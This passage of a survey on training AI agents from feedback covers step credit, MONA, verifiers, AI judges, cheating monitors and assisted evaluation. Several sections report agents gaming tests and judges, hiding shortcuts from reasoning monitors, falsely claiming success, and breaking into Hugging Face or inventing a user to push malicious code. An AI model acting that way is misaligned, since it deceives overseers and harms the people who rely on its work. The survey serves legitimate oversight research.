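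Zhang proves that without such a restart, or strong assumptions, it may be impossible to tell from records even whether an action helps or harms. Suppose an agent sees a warning light that its log omits. It reboots a server only when the light is on, which is half the time, and every job succeeds. In one possible world, the jobs would have failed without those reboots, and rebooting when the light was off would have been harmless. Rebooting then raises the success rate by 50 points on average. In another world, the reboots made no difference, and rebooting when the light was off would have ruined the job, so rebooting lowers the success rate by 50 points on average. The logs are identical in both worlds, so collecting more of them would not show whether rebooting helps or harms.

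### Approving a step before its results are known

So far, step-level feedback has been meant to make training more efficient, but it can also be a safeguard. However, even if every step is judged correctly, an agent may still learn an unwanted strategy spread over several steps if training adds up the rewards and gives earlier steps credit for later ones. For example, the agent could accept a slightly lower score on one step to make its later work easier to pass.

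*MONA* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes to remove this incentive. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning, ignoring any discount for delay, credits an action with everything that follows:

ordinary credit for step t = r_t + r_(t+1) + … + r_T

With *MONA*, an action gets credit only for its immediate reward and for an overseer's approval:

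*MONA* credit for step t = immediate reward_t + approval_t

The approval reflects how much the overseer expects the action to improve the agent's prospects. The agent can therefore learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that the overseer can foresee. Training then goes as follows:

1. The agent takes a step in its task.
2. The overseer, a person or a model, looks at the step and scores how useful it seems for the rest of the task.
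3. Training makes the step more or less likely according to that approval and any immediate reward, as though the task ended there.
4. The agent continues, and later rewards do not flow back to the earlier step.

The overseer has to base approval on a prediction of how a step will turn out. If the overseer waited for the outcome and then approved whatever had worked, later results would affect the credit given to the earlier step.

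Suppose an agent writes tests for a program, then writes the program, and gets a reward of 1 if the program passes. If programs pass thorough tests 60% of the time and trivial tests 98% of the time, ordinary reinforcement learning credits thorough tests with 0.60 and trivial ones with 0.98, so the agent learns to write trivial tests. With *MONA*, an overseer might score thorough tests 0.9 and trivial ones 0.2, and the reward for passing would apply only to writing the program.

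One of the paper's three experiments used a language model on a task like this. Ordinary training raised the measured reward by making the tests easier to pass, while training with *MONA* produced better programs at a lower measured reward. In another experiment, an agent handled loan applications where past decisions had favoured some nationalities. Ordinary training taught it to pass the applicant's nationality from one step to the next in disguised form. In the third, a simple grid game, a robot was supposed to push one box into a hole under a camera. Ordinary training taught it to block the camera and push in more boxes. Agents trained with *MONA* avoided these strategies in both the loan and grid experiments.

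*MONA* also argues that its method gives an agent no reason to develop plans that its overseer can't understand. Such a plan earns no extra approval, and carrying it out probably has some downside. This is useful for long tasks, where the evaluator sees only a small part of what happens.

However, *MONA* also keeps the agent from learning good strategies whose value its overseer doesn't foresee. Suppose an agent repairing the online shop could raise its chance of success from 60% to 80% by first building a tool to replay old payments. If the overseer thinks the tool is a waste of time, it will give it low approval, and the agent won't learn to build it. An agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning could discover the tool's value by trial and error. This loss should grow as agents become better at their work than the people or models who oversee them.

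*MONA* also doesn't prevent reward hacking within a single step. If the overseer approves tests that only look thorough, the agent will learn to write them. The paper considers this a good trade because a trick within one step is easier to deal with than one spread over many. That seems right when the steps are small. But a step as long as a day of unsupervised work leaves plenty of room for a complicated trick, and smaller steps require more judgements from the overseer.

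### Feedback on written reasoning

Many models produce written reasoning before each action, and this reasoning sometimes includes statements that they are about to take a shortcut. Process feedback that penalises these statements can make the reasoning less reliable as evidence of what the agent is doing.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61% over the course of training, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

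Features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common in the model's solutions, though someone who read only its reasoning could have concluded that it was becoming more honest. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same proportion, every 100 shortcuts at the start became 126, and the number that went unmentioned rose from about 11 to about 46.

A likely explanation is that the model could avoid the penalty and keep the reward from its shortcuts by not writing about them, whereas giving up the shortcuts would have lost that reward. Google also examined a comparable run in which the grader couldn't see the model's reasoning, and the wording stayed roughly constant. This supports the view that the penalty caused the change.

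The run was small and did not contribute to any released model, so the figures may not carry over to other models. The reasoning was also still useful at the end, when the model mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts. But the decline was worrying enough that Google cites it as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Developers can still penalise shortcuts in the agent's actions, though this gives a model some incentive to hide them there as well.

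### How far a single late score can go

Agents can learn long tasks from a score at the end. Zhang's survey attributes the reasoning abilities of OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1 to outcome rewards, and the experiments with agents also support this conclusion. The last column below shows how much of the total improvement came from training on outcomes alone.

| Task and model size | Before training | Outcome only | With step credit | Share from outcome alone |
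|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus, 4 billion (Tao and colleagues) | 7.2 | 30.0 | 35.6 | 80% |
| BrowseComp-Plus, 30 billion (Tao and colleagues) | 8.4 | 36.4 | 42.6 | 82% |
| ALFWorld, 1.5 billion (Huo and colleagues) | 4.1 | 77.9 | 95.3 | 81% |
| ALFWorld, 7 billion (Huo and colleagues) | 14.8 | 83.3 | 96.0 | 84% |
| Programming with a simulated user, 8 billion (Zhou and colleagues) | 22.4 | 34.4 | 40.4 | 67% |

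Crediting individual steps clearly helps, but most of the gain comes without it. Huo's team took many of its comparison figures from another paper, so the ALFWorld comparisons are less tightly controlled than the BrowseComp-Plus ones.

Poor step credit can give worse results than no step credit, as with the learned value function on ALFWorld or SWEET-RL without the reference code. A developer with plenty of computing power and a reliable check may reasonably prefer to run more attempts instead of crediting individual steps. However, the tasks in the table are fairly short, with at most 60 tool calls per attempt in Tao's training and 50 steps in ALFWorld. The case for step credit should be stronger when each attempt takes 12 hours.

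All of this assumes that the final score is correct. Suppose the person who wrote the hospital's check had also overlooked the waiting patients, so that it accepted 31 days as the right answer. Better credit assignment would then teach the agent the mistake faster. GRPO would reward every step of the attempts that deleted those patients, while TRACE would assign credit more precisely. Calculating the average would earn credit because it makes "31 days" much easier to predict, and a deletion just before the calculation would earn some too, because each step shares in the credit of the next two.

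## Tests, rubrics and AI judges in place of human ratings

People rarely score an agent's training attempts. Most agent training in 2026 relies on automatic checks, usually test suites, according to *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a study by Alibaba's Qwen team. Rubrics and AI judges extend training to work that tests can't score. People now contribute mainly by writing the tests, rubrics and principles beforehand and checking the graders afterwards. A mistake in this work can do more damage than a careless rating, because one faulty grader may score thousands of attempts.

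### Written principles instead of labels

For its early assistants, Anthropic paid crowdworkers to label which of two answers was less harmful. The workers tended to reward evasive answers, so the assistants often refused to discuss controversial subjects. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath et al., 2022) replaced these labels with about ten principles in plain language.

In this method, a model answers a harmful request, criticises the answer using one of the principles, and rewrites it. After several rounds, developers fine-tune the model on the rewritten answers. The fine-tuned model then writes two answers to each harmful prompt, and an AI judge picks the one that better fits a principle. Developers train a reward model on these choices, together with human comparisons of helpfulness, and continue as in ordinary RLHF.

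Crowdworkers found the resulting model less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained on human labels of harm. But Anthropic had told the crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, which probably favoured the new model.

Ten principles are much easier to read and understand than tens of thousands of labels. Developers can also change a principle without collecting new data. But an AI judge decides what the principles mean in each case, and Bai and colleagues warned that automating decisions may obscure how they are made. They admitted choosing their principles in a "fairly ad hoc" way. Training still maximises a learned reward, so the policy can exploit errors in that reward.

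### Rubrics for single tasks

A principle applies to every answer, while a rubric can list what a good answer to one particular question should contain. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, gave each question 7 to 20 criteria, with weights such as 1.0 for an essential one and 0.3 for an optional one. An AI judge marks each criterion c_j as met (1) or not (0), and the reward is the weighted share that the answer meets:

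reward = Σ w_j × c_j / Σ w_j

With a single criterion, such as "matches the known answer", this becomes an ordinary verifiable reward of 0 or 1.

Suppose the rubric for the hospital report has four criteria: the report counts patients who are still waiting (weight 1.0), explains how it treated missing dates (0.7), gives an average wait in days (1.0) and charts each clinic (0.3). The report that left out 2,000 patients meets only the last two, so it scores 1.3/3.0, or 0.43. If the rubric's writer had also overlooked missing dates, the rubric would lack the first two criteria and the same report would get a perfect score of 1.3/1.3.

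Gunjal's team trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO on medical questions and tested it on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians.

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| AI judge's overall rating | 23.9% |
| AI judge's rating, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| Rubrics that an AI model wrote without reference answers | 32.0% |
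| Rubrics that people wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubrics that an AI model wrote from reference answers | 35.9% |

The reference answer alone accounts for nearly two-thirds of the gain from the worst result to the best, so much of the benefit comes from expert knowledge rather than the checklist format. In these runs, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one score, which worked better than adding up fixed weights. Rubrics for individual questions also did better than a generic rubric for all questions.

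The main experiments used the same small judge model in training and evaluation, so the policy may partly have learned what that judge scores highly. But training with rubrics also improved accuracy by up to 7% in relative terms on multiple-choice science questions, which can be scored without a judge.

Rubrics can also supplement a test. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalise faulty reasoning behind a correct mathematical answer, which a check of the answer alone would miss.

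### Three demands on a verifier

*The Verification Horizon* judges every verifier by three standards. It has to be scalable enough for training, faithful to what the user wants, and robust when a model optimises against it. The Qwen team argues that common verifiers meet at most two of these.

| Verifier | Cheap at scale | True to intent | Robust under optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | Yes | Only in part | Relatively |
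| AI judges | Yes | Yes | No |
| Human experts | No | Yes | Yes |

The last row is too favourable to people, since Wen's evaluators accepted more wrong answers after a model had trained on flawed rewards. The table is still a useful guide to the team's four experiments, which begin with tests and rely increasingly on open-ended judgement.

### Tests, with a monitor for cheating

The team builds coding tasks from real changes to software projects on GitHub. A program separates each change into the repair and its tests, then restores the project to its broken state for the agent to repair. The tests must fail on the broken version and pass on the original repair, but this doesn't guarantee that they match the instructions. Some instructions refer to private Slack discussions that the agent can't read, and some tests pass only if the agent reproduces a typo from the original code.

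An AI agent therefore inspects the tasks before training. Its best version judged whether tests matched instructions with 76% precision and 87% recall. Faulty tasks were much more common among those the model never solved, so a task that looks very hard may be broken.

Even a sound test checks only the finished code, not how the agent produced it. In 4.3% of training attempts, the agent retrieved an existing solution. Those attempts passed 72% of the time, compared with 60% overall, so training on test results alone would encourage the agent to retrieve solutions.

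The team added a monitor that checks the whole trajectory, including commands, network access and the files that the agent opened. If the trajectory matches a known form of cheating, such as looking up the original repair, training applies a penalty. After each stretch of training, an AI reviewer examined new attempts and added recurring tricks to the monitor's list. These are the average results on three versions of SWE-bench, with the total calculated from the other two rows:

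| Outcome | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests by a method that the monitor flags | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed the tests without being flagged | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed the tests in total | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The total pass rate fell by almost eight points while clean solutions rose by twenty, so a developer who looked only at test results would have chosen the model that cheated.

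The penalty and the measured cheating rate both came from the same monitor. Any trick it missed counts as a clean solution, so 0.56% probably understates the remaining cheating. The rise in clean solutions is still large enough to suggest that the model learned to solve more tasks without cheating.

### A judge that uses the web page

A web page can run without errors and still have an ugly layout or a broken menu. For web page tasks, the team first gave an AI judge the code, screenshots and a checklist averaging about 26 items. Its ranking of eight models correlated well with the human ranking (0.81 to 0.91, depending on the judge), but it agreed with people in only 34% to 41% of individual contests between models. Ties may explain some of this gap. The low agreement is more worrying for training than the high correlation is reassuring, because training rewards individual outputs rather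 than a model's average.

An AI judge that reads only code and screenshots can't check whether a form works. The judge also gave higher scores to longer code, so models wrote longer and longer code during training.

In the team's interactive judge, one model plans a list of clicks, scrolls and form entries, a browser carries them out on the page, and another model scores the recording and the code against the rubric. With this judge as the reward, test scores were higher and code length stayed stable.

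The team also used the judge to pick the best of four attempts and fine-tuned a model on the selected pages. The model's score rose from 78 to 84 on an internal human evaluation. The judge needs little compute because every click is planned in advance, but this also means it can't try something new when a page responds unexpectedly.

### Users' corrections as feedback

The Qwen team collected 125,528 trajectories of everyday programming, in which senior engineers at its company worked with a coding assistant. An AI judge read each of the engineers' replies for signs of approval or rejection. "No, revert it" counts as a rejection, and repeating the request in different words can too. The judge had to cite the user's words as evidence, record separately whether a complaint was fair, and mark unclear cases as neutral.

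Excluding the opening requests, 76.6% of the reactions were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. The team trained on them with a version of KTO, a relative of DPO that uses outputs marked good or bad instead of pairs. This training makes the model more likely than the starting model to produce work that users approved, and less likely to produce work they rejected. The model simply learns to imitate work that drew a neutral reaction.

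On SWE-bench Verified, this method scored 59.8%, compared with 54.2% for fine-tuning on all the responses equally. On an internal benchmark, the score rose from 14.8% to 28.1%. Discarding the rejected responses made results worse than ordinary fine-tuning, probably because a response that fails overall can still contain many good steps.

*The Verification Horizon* calls users the most faithful verifiers. The GPT-4o update and the experiments on manipulating simulated users seem to contradict this, but the feedback here differs from a thumbs-up button. The users were professionals checking their own work, and they complained far more often than they praised, which leaves less room for flattery. They could still complain only about faults they noticed. If a hospital manager accepts the report and asks for slides, the judge's rules count that as implicit approval, even if the report has faults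 the manager missed.

### An agent that inspects a whole project

When an agent builds a complete program from a written specification, nobody can prepare tests for every possible design, so the team's fourth verifier is another agent. It turns the specification into a checklist, examines the code, writes and runs tests, and gives an overall score.

To check this evaluator, the team compared its scores with test results for up to four AI-written versions of each of 104 projects that already had test suites. Early evaluators often read the code without running it, or tested single functions in a program that wouldn't start. Some repaired the code before grading it, or excused failed tests.

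With new instructions that addressed each of these faults, the evaluator picked the best version 67.4% of the time, up from 57.9%. An even longer list of rules lowered this to 59.6%. Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest model the team tried, picked the best version 70.4% of the time with the better instructions.

The evaluator's effect on training was modest. Fine-tuning a model on 9,139 randomly chosen attempts raised its score from 11.4 to 21.6. Using 9,139 attempts approved by the evaluator instead raised it to 23.5, and using all 19,050 available attempts raised it to 24.8. The team used the evaluator only to choose examples, not as a reward in reinforcement learning, so it is still unknown how reliable its judgments would be if a model were trained to maximise its approval.

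### Whether every fixed reward wears out

The Qwen team concludes that no fixed reward function stays effective as models improve. A stronger model may find new ways to exploit the reward, or it may legitimately get full marks on everything, which leaves GRPO without a training signal.

The coding experiment supports the worry about exploitation. Without the monitor, the test pass rate could stay high late in training while the rate of clean solutions fell sharply. But the experiment compared an updated monitor with no monitor, so it doesn't show how quickly a monitor would have failed without updates, which is what the claim is about.

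*The Verification Horizon* also cites Rice's theorem, which rules out a general procedure for deciding any non-trivial property of what programs do. A perfect universal checker for code is therefore impossible. But this is true regardless of the model's ability, so it isn't evidence that a particular check gets worse as models improve.

The conclusion seems right for goals that tests and rubrics describe only partly, including those of most software, but it is too broad as a general rule. A sound program for checking formal proofs doesn't become less accurate as the proofs get more sophisticated. It stops being useful for training once the model can prove every statement in the dataset, but adding new statements fixes that without changing the checker.

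### How well AI judges recognise success

People also have to check the AI judges, and several teams have done this for agents that operate a computer. Tencent's Youtu-Agent team built *CUARewardBench* (2025) from 272 trajectories that people had labelled as successes or failures. The most accurate single judge, an open model, was right 82% of the time.

An AI judge can be accurate on a mixed set of tasks and still do much worse on the hard ones. *OSReward* includes 284 difficult trajectories, mostly ones its human annotators had disagreed about. Claude Opus 4.8 was nearly 90% accurate on the full set but 69.7% accurate on these. The agent had failed in about 70% of them, so a judge that rejected every trajectory would have scored about the same.

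In about two-thirds of their errors in *OSReward*, the judges accepted an unfinished task as complete. Removing the agent's written thoughts and actions from the record changed 22.7% of verdicts, while altering the screenshots changed only 5% to 7%. The judges evidently rely heavily on the agent's own account, and an agent can confidently claim success at the end of a failed run. This closely resembles the case that Lang's team modelled with hidden error messages, except that the evaluator here is a machine rather than a person.

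More judges help only a little if they make the same mistakes. A majority vote of the top three judges gained about one point over the best judge. For 99% of trajectories, at least one judge in the full pool was right, but a developer wouldn't know which one.

*CUARewardBench* tried accepting a verdict only when all three judge set-ups agreed. Its published rates imply that they agreed on about 65% of trajectories and were right on about 92% of those. Discarding the rest may be worthwhile when new attempts are easy to generate, but it would remove the hard cases from training. The paper didn't test the method in reinforcement learning.

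In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) got better results by redesigning the procedure. Their Universal Verifier writes a rubric before it sees the trajectory, because a judge that writes the rubric while reading the trajectory tends to fit its criteria to whatever the agent did. It then finds the most relevant screenshots for each criterion and checks the agent's claims against them. A separate pass looks for unwanted side effects, such as buying a warranty that nobody requested.

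On trajectories labeled by in-house experts, an older judge called WebVoyager approved 45% of failed runs, and the new verifier approved 1%. On a second set, labeled by outside annotators, the rates were 60% and 8%. The new verifier also rejected nearly a third of successful runs in both sets, which wastes useful attempts but is probably safer than rewarding failures. With the newer underlying model, WebVoyager approved 10% of failed runs in the in-house set but rejected 44% of successful ones, up from 24%.

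All this takes expert time, though less than labelling every step. The human checks for *OSReward* took about 800 hours for 1,019 trajectories, or 47 minutes each, including the work of three annotators and reviews of disagreements. A human expert spent three weeks designing the Universal Verifier. An AI agent starting from blank prompts reached about 70% of the verifier's quality in a day, and another run improved on the expert's finished version. Both runs still needed human labels to measure progress.

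The judges also cost money to run. Judging the *OSReward* set once with Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $100, so a million similar verdicts would cost nearly $100,000. *OSReward* trained a judge that costs 30 to 60 times less than frontier models. The larger version of this judge scores 85.6% on the full set but 62.7% on the hard cases.

### Agreement on the outcome and on the process

A judge can recognise that an agent finished a task but misjudge how the agent did it. The studies in this table use different measures, so it is best to compare the two columns within each row.

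| Source | Measure | Outcome | Process |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CUARewardBench* | Accuracy of the best single judge | 82.0% | 67.9% |
| *OSReward* | Best judge's accuracy on outcomes, and average recall on quality | 89.7% | 63.5% |
| Rosset and colleagues, in-house labels | Kappa between verifier and people | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Rosset and colleagues, outside labels | Kappa between verifier and people | 0.58 | 0.43 |
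| Rosset and colleagues, outside labels | Kappa between people | 0.53 to 0.57 | 0.36 to 0.45 |

"Process" also means something different in each study. In *CUARewardBench*, the judge decides whether an important step helped or hurt. In *OSReward*, it grades how efficiently a successful run served the user's request. A judge that gave every run the same grade would score about 42% on that task. Rosset's team scores how well the agent handled what it could control, so an agent that finds the right product but can't get past a login page gets full marks for process and fails on outcome.

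Rosset and colleagues conclude that their verifier agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other. This is impressive for judging outcomes, but less so for judging process, where agreement between people is low. People agreed much more in *OSWorld-Pro*, where detailed rules defined each step label. So part of the problem is that both people and AI judges lack a precise definition of good work.

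### Choices the user never heard about

A user may want to approve a decision to delete incomplete records, because it changes which patients the average describes. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, test whether an AI monitor can find choices of this kind. Their benchmark, AgentMonBench, has 300 software examples in three equal parts:

- *SpecGAP* removes requirements from a task description. The monitor has to find important behaviour in the code that the shortened description leaves open.
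- *SilentSwap* makes five changes to each program that contradict its description but pass all the existing tests. One replaces an exact-match score with a looser measure of similarity.
- *FeedbackTrace* uses real sessions up to the moment when a user objected. The monitor has to identify the decision that the user was about to question.

None of the eight models tested as monitors did this reliably. When they read the original record, the best score for matching the decision that users questioned was 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1. The task was harder with long records. In *FeedbackTrace*, the average rate at which three of the monitors found any of the right evidence fell from 0.667 in the shortest third of sessions to 0.422 in the longest third.

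Sun's team also built a tool that sorts the record into linked groups of requests, actions and results before the monitor reads it. The tool raised the rate in the longest sessions by 0.108 and improved most scores. The best match with the users' concerns barely changed, at 0.52, so a monitor may find the right passage without identifying why it matters.

Sun and colleagues used two AI judges for the scores that depend on meaning, so those scores share some of the weaknesses of other AI judges. *FeedbackTrace* also includes only choices that a user noticed and disputed. The hospital's missing patients would not appear in it, because nobody complained. *SilentSwap* partly fills this gap by planting 500 changes across its 100 examples. These changes are direct evidence of how much a program can get wrong while passing its tests.

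### How tests and judges get hacked

The simplest way for an agent to hack a test is to find the answer, for instance in a project's history or on the internet. The agent may also change the test or write code that handles only the test cases it can see. If an AI judge grades the work, the agent can add material that the judge tends to reward, claim success without evidence, or write text that looks like the judge's own verdict.

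In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mainly to learn how the evaluation scored them, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

A monitor that starts out accurate can stop being useful during training. Suppose honest attempts succeed 60% of the time and two kinds of cheating always pass the tests. The monitor catches the common kind and reduces its score to zero, but misses a rare kind that appears once in a thousand attempts. The rare kind still scores 1, while honest work averages 0.6, so training makes it more common. After enough training, the monitor misses most of the remaining cheating.

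Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, propose a way to avoid this problem. When a monitor detects cheating, their method stores what the model learns from that attempt only in a separate set of parameters, which developers delete after training. In their experiments, deleting these parameters could also remove forms of cheating that the monitor had missed. The experiments used small models and simple monitors, so it is too early to say whether the method would work for a large agent.

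### Christiano's warning and the case for repairs

Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 experiment that launched RLHF, has become one of the most prominent critics of training for high scores. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports that he said at a lecture in Toronto in November that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He argued that training rewards AI systems for scoring well rather than for helping people, and that more capable systems are learning to game the grading. As an example, he cited a Claude agent that, during a safety evaluation, posted malicious code and invented a second user to persuade the software's maintainer to accept it.

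Developers can, however, repair graders as they fail. The Qwen team updated its monitor to look for new tricks, and Rosset's team cut false approvals from 45% to 1%. In both cases, the grader only had to be good enough for the model it was grading.

Christiano partly agrees. According to the summary in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview from the same month, he expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models, but he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.

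The case for repairs is strongest when failures are visible and reversible. If an agent copies a solution from GitHub, developers can read the log, change the reward and train again. Repairs are much less reassuring when a hack looks like good work to every available judge, or when its first visible effect is serious harm outside the training environment. The experiments with coding agents and web pages give good reason to keep improving graders, but they don't test either of these cases. They also can't confirm Christiano's estimate of the danger, which is a judgement about future systems.

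## Helping evaluators with AI critiques and smaller questions

Developers can use AI critiques or smaller questions to help a person reach a verdict, instead of replacing that person with an AI judge. *Human-AI Complementarity* argues for keeping a person involved because people and AI systems have complementary strengths and weaknesses.

### Splitting up the hospital report

Few managers could say whether the hospital agent's report is right by reading 120 steps of log. Most could deal with these questions:

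| Question | Answer | Who can answer it |
|---|---|---|
| How many referrals did the agent load, and how many did it average? | 12,000 and 10,000 | A model with the log |
| Which step removed the other 2,000? | Step 40, which deleted rows with missing values | A model with the log |
| What was missing from those rows? | The appointment date | A model with the original file |
| Why would a referral have no appointment date? | The patient is still waiting | Someone who knows the hospital's records |
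| Should the average include patients who are still waiting? | Yes | The manager |

The manager can check the first three answers in a few minutes, but someone has to think to ask about the number of referrals. A manager who asked only whether the code ran and whether every clinic had a chart would get a truthful yes to both questions and approve the report.

*Iterated amplification*, which Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei proposed in 2018, turns this kind of splitting into a training method:

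1. A person takes a question that is too hard for the current model and splits it into smaller ones.
2. Copies of the current model answer the smaller questions.
3. The person combines their answers into an answer to the original question.
4. The model trains to give that combined answer directly.
5. The improved model answers the smaller questions in the next round, so the person can start from harder ones.

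If the person splits every question into five, the model learns in the first round to do the work of five copies of its earlier self. After three rounds it does the work of 125 copies (5³) of the original model, though the person never combines more than five answers at a time. The 2018 experiments used small algorithmic problems, with a program in place of the person, so they give no evidence on how well people can split real questions.

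*Recursive reward modelling*, which Leike and colleagues proposed the same year, keeps the usual RLHF procedure but gives the rater trained assistants:

1. Developers use ordinary RLHF to train helpers on tasks that people can judge, such as summarising a log or finding where a row count changed.
2. A rater uses the helpers to compare two attempts at a harder task, such as the hospital report.
3. These comparisons train a reward model, which then trains an agent for the harder task.
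4. That agent helps people judge something harder still, such as a plan for cutting waiting times across the hospital group.

### What both methods assume

Using smaller questions requires a task that divides into parts someone can judge separately. A wrong spreadsheet formula sits in one cell, but other mistakes show only when parts are compared. For example, one chapter of a hospital's plan may include hiring 40 nurses while another includes a recruitment freeze. Each chapter looks fine alone, and only someone who already suspects a conflict would ask about it.

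Small errors also must not add up. If a verdict needs 125 answers and each is right 99% of the time, all of them are right only 28% of the time (0.99¹²⁵). Asking every question three times and taking the majority answer would raise this to about 96%, but only if the three answers err independently. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that AI systems' outputs are more correlated than people's because the systems share weights, data and training.

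The third assumption is that the helper doesn't mislead the person it helps. A helper trained on human approval is under the same pressure to win it as any other policy, and the same paper warns that such training concentrates mistakes where reviewers are least likely to catch them. The manager could look up the number of rows if the helper misreported it, but might well believe a false explanation that referrals without dates are usually duplicates.

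### From book summaries to code review

In 2021, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI tried splitting up the task of summarising a whole book, which takes people many hours. A version of GPT-3 summarised short sections, then summarised groups of those summaries, and so on until there was a single summary. Raters could judge each step from the text being summarised, without reading the book. The team then asked people who had read the books to rate summaries of 40 of them. About 5% of the model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, roughly the average for summaries written by people, and 15% scored 5. Many read more like a list of events than an account of the story, as would be expected if cutting a book into sections loses some of its meaning.

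A year later, Saunders and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained models to criticise summaries. People who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who worked alone. However, the models could sometimes correctly classify an answer as bad without pointing out what was wrong with it.

OpenAI then moved to code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that reads a question and an answer and writes comments on quoted passages of the answer. Such a critic is hard to train because raters can't easily tell whether a critique has missed something. Contractors therefore inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and wrote down what they had done, so they knew what a critique should find. They checked that an existing critic missed each bug at least some of the time, then ranked several critiques of the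 altered code. The rest of the training was ordinary RLHF, with a reward model and PPO.

The comparison group consisted of contractors from the pool that trained ChatGPT. They had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of 50 minutes on each review. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than they did, and raters preferred model-written critiques to theirs more than 80% of the time. McAleese and colleagues attributed the difference mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, and secondarily to their limited knowledge of particular software libraries.

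CriticGPT also raised far more false alarms than people did. Some of the bugs it reported didn't exist, and others were trivial. A longer list of complaints is more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include an imaginary one. When contractors started from CriticGPT's comments, they deleted many and occasionally added their own. These joint reviews were about as thorough as CriticGPT's and contained fewer false alarms, though still more than reviews by people alone. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that raters preferred the joint reviews to reviews by people alone more than 60% of the time.

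The team also ran the critic over ChatGPT training data that a rater had called "flawless", most of which wasn't code. When the critic reported a problem, a second person who saw the critique agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second raters marked "flawless" answers down that far only 6% of the time. The difference is encouraging, but the figures aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers in which the critic reported a problem, and people can be swayed by a critique into seeing a fault.

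McAleese and colleagues did not test whether labels made with a critic's help train a better model, which is the question that matters most for RLHF, because they considered the experiment too expensive. They also note that this approach could fail if the critic removes some human biases but adds consistent ones of its own, which a reward model would learn.

### Critics for agent work

CriticGPT reviewed short pieces of code in a single file. An agent's log is much longer, which makes false alarms a bigger problem. Suppose a critic wrongly flags 2% of steps and has an 80% chance of catching a real mistake. In a 120-step log with one mistake, it would raise on average about 2.4 false alarms and 0.8 correct warnings, so about three-quarters of its warnings would waste the evaluator's time.

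*Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) measured how accurate such warnings are. Open models acted as critics, judging each step of agents' work in customer support for online shops and in data analysis, using only what had happened up to that step. Three data scientists, each with more than ten years' experience, then reviewed the flagged steps with the whole trajectory available. For the best critic, about 88% of flags pointed to a real error, but only about 65% of all flags also explained the error correctly.

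Checking the warnings took 20 to 30 minutes per trajectory. Pisupati and colleagues cite about two hours for labelling an agent's attempt at a real software problem from scratch, although the tasks differ too much for an exact comparison. Evaluators save much of that time by skipping the unflagged steps, and the study doesn't count errors that the critics missed. If a critic didn't flag the command at step 40, the evaluator would have no particular reason to read it.

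AI critics are getting cheaper and better at finding where a run went wrong. *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (Phan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that Huawei has deployed on its agent platform. On one public set of trajectories, the tool picked the step that humans had labeled as the failure 20 to 35 percentage points more often than an earlier tool did, at about a sixth of the cost.

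*CoworkerBench* (2026), a benchmark of agents doing office work, provides some of the best evidence for splitting the judgement itself into smaller questions. When OpenAI's Astra 6.2 had a list of specific checks for each task, it agreed with the benchmark's own judge on 178 of 180 runs. Without the list, it agreed only 70% of the time. The list therefore contains much of the expertise, as with the hospital's question about row counts, and someone still has to write it.

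The benchmark's developers also used a critic to find faults in the tasks. They tuned it to flag every possible defect, even if that meant more false alarms. A quality-control team then judged each finding, and researchers fixed the defects that they also confirmed. This division of labour is sensible when people have time to check the whole list.

### Sandwiching

Researchers can't test whether assisted evaluation works on problems that nobody can solve, because they would have no correct answers to compare with. In 2021, Cotra proposed a workaround now called *sandwiching*. Researchers choose a task on which the model is more capable than the participants but less reliable than experts. The participants try to get correct answers from the model without the experts' help, and the experts then mark the results. If non-experts with AI help can match experts, the same technique might work when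 the model knows more than any expert.

Bowman and colleagues ran the first such experiment in 2022. Participants chatted with a language model while answering exam questions from MMLU, a test covering many academic subjects, and questions about long stories from a dataset called QuALITY. On QuALITY they had five minutes, too little to read the story. On both tests, people with the model did better than either people or the model alone. That is easier than matching experts, but it was a surprisingly good result for plain conversation.

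A person and a model can also outscore either one alone without the person catching any of the model's mistakes, which is less encouraging. Suppose a person is sure of the answers to 30% of four-option questions and guesses the rest, for a score of 47.5%. A model gets 70% right and is equally accurate on the questions the person knows and the ones they don't. If the person answers the questions they know and copies the model on the rest, they score 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7, or 79%. Once the model knows everything the person knows, this strategy scores no better than the model alone.

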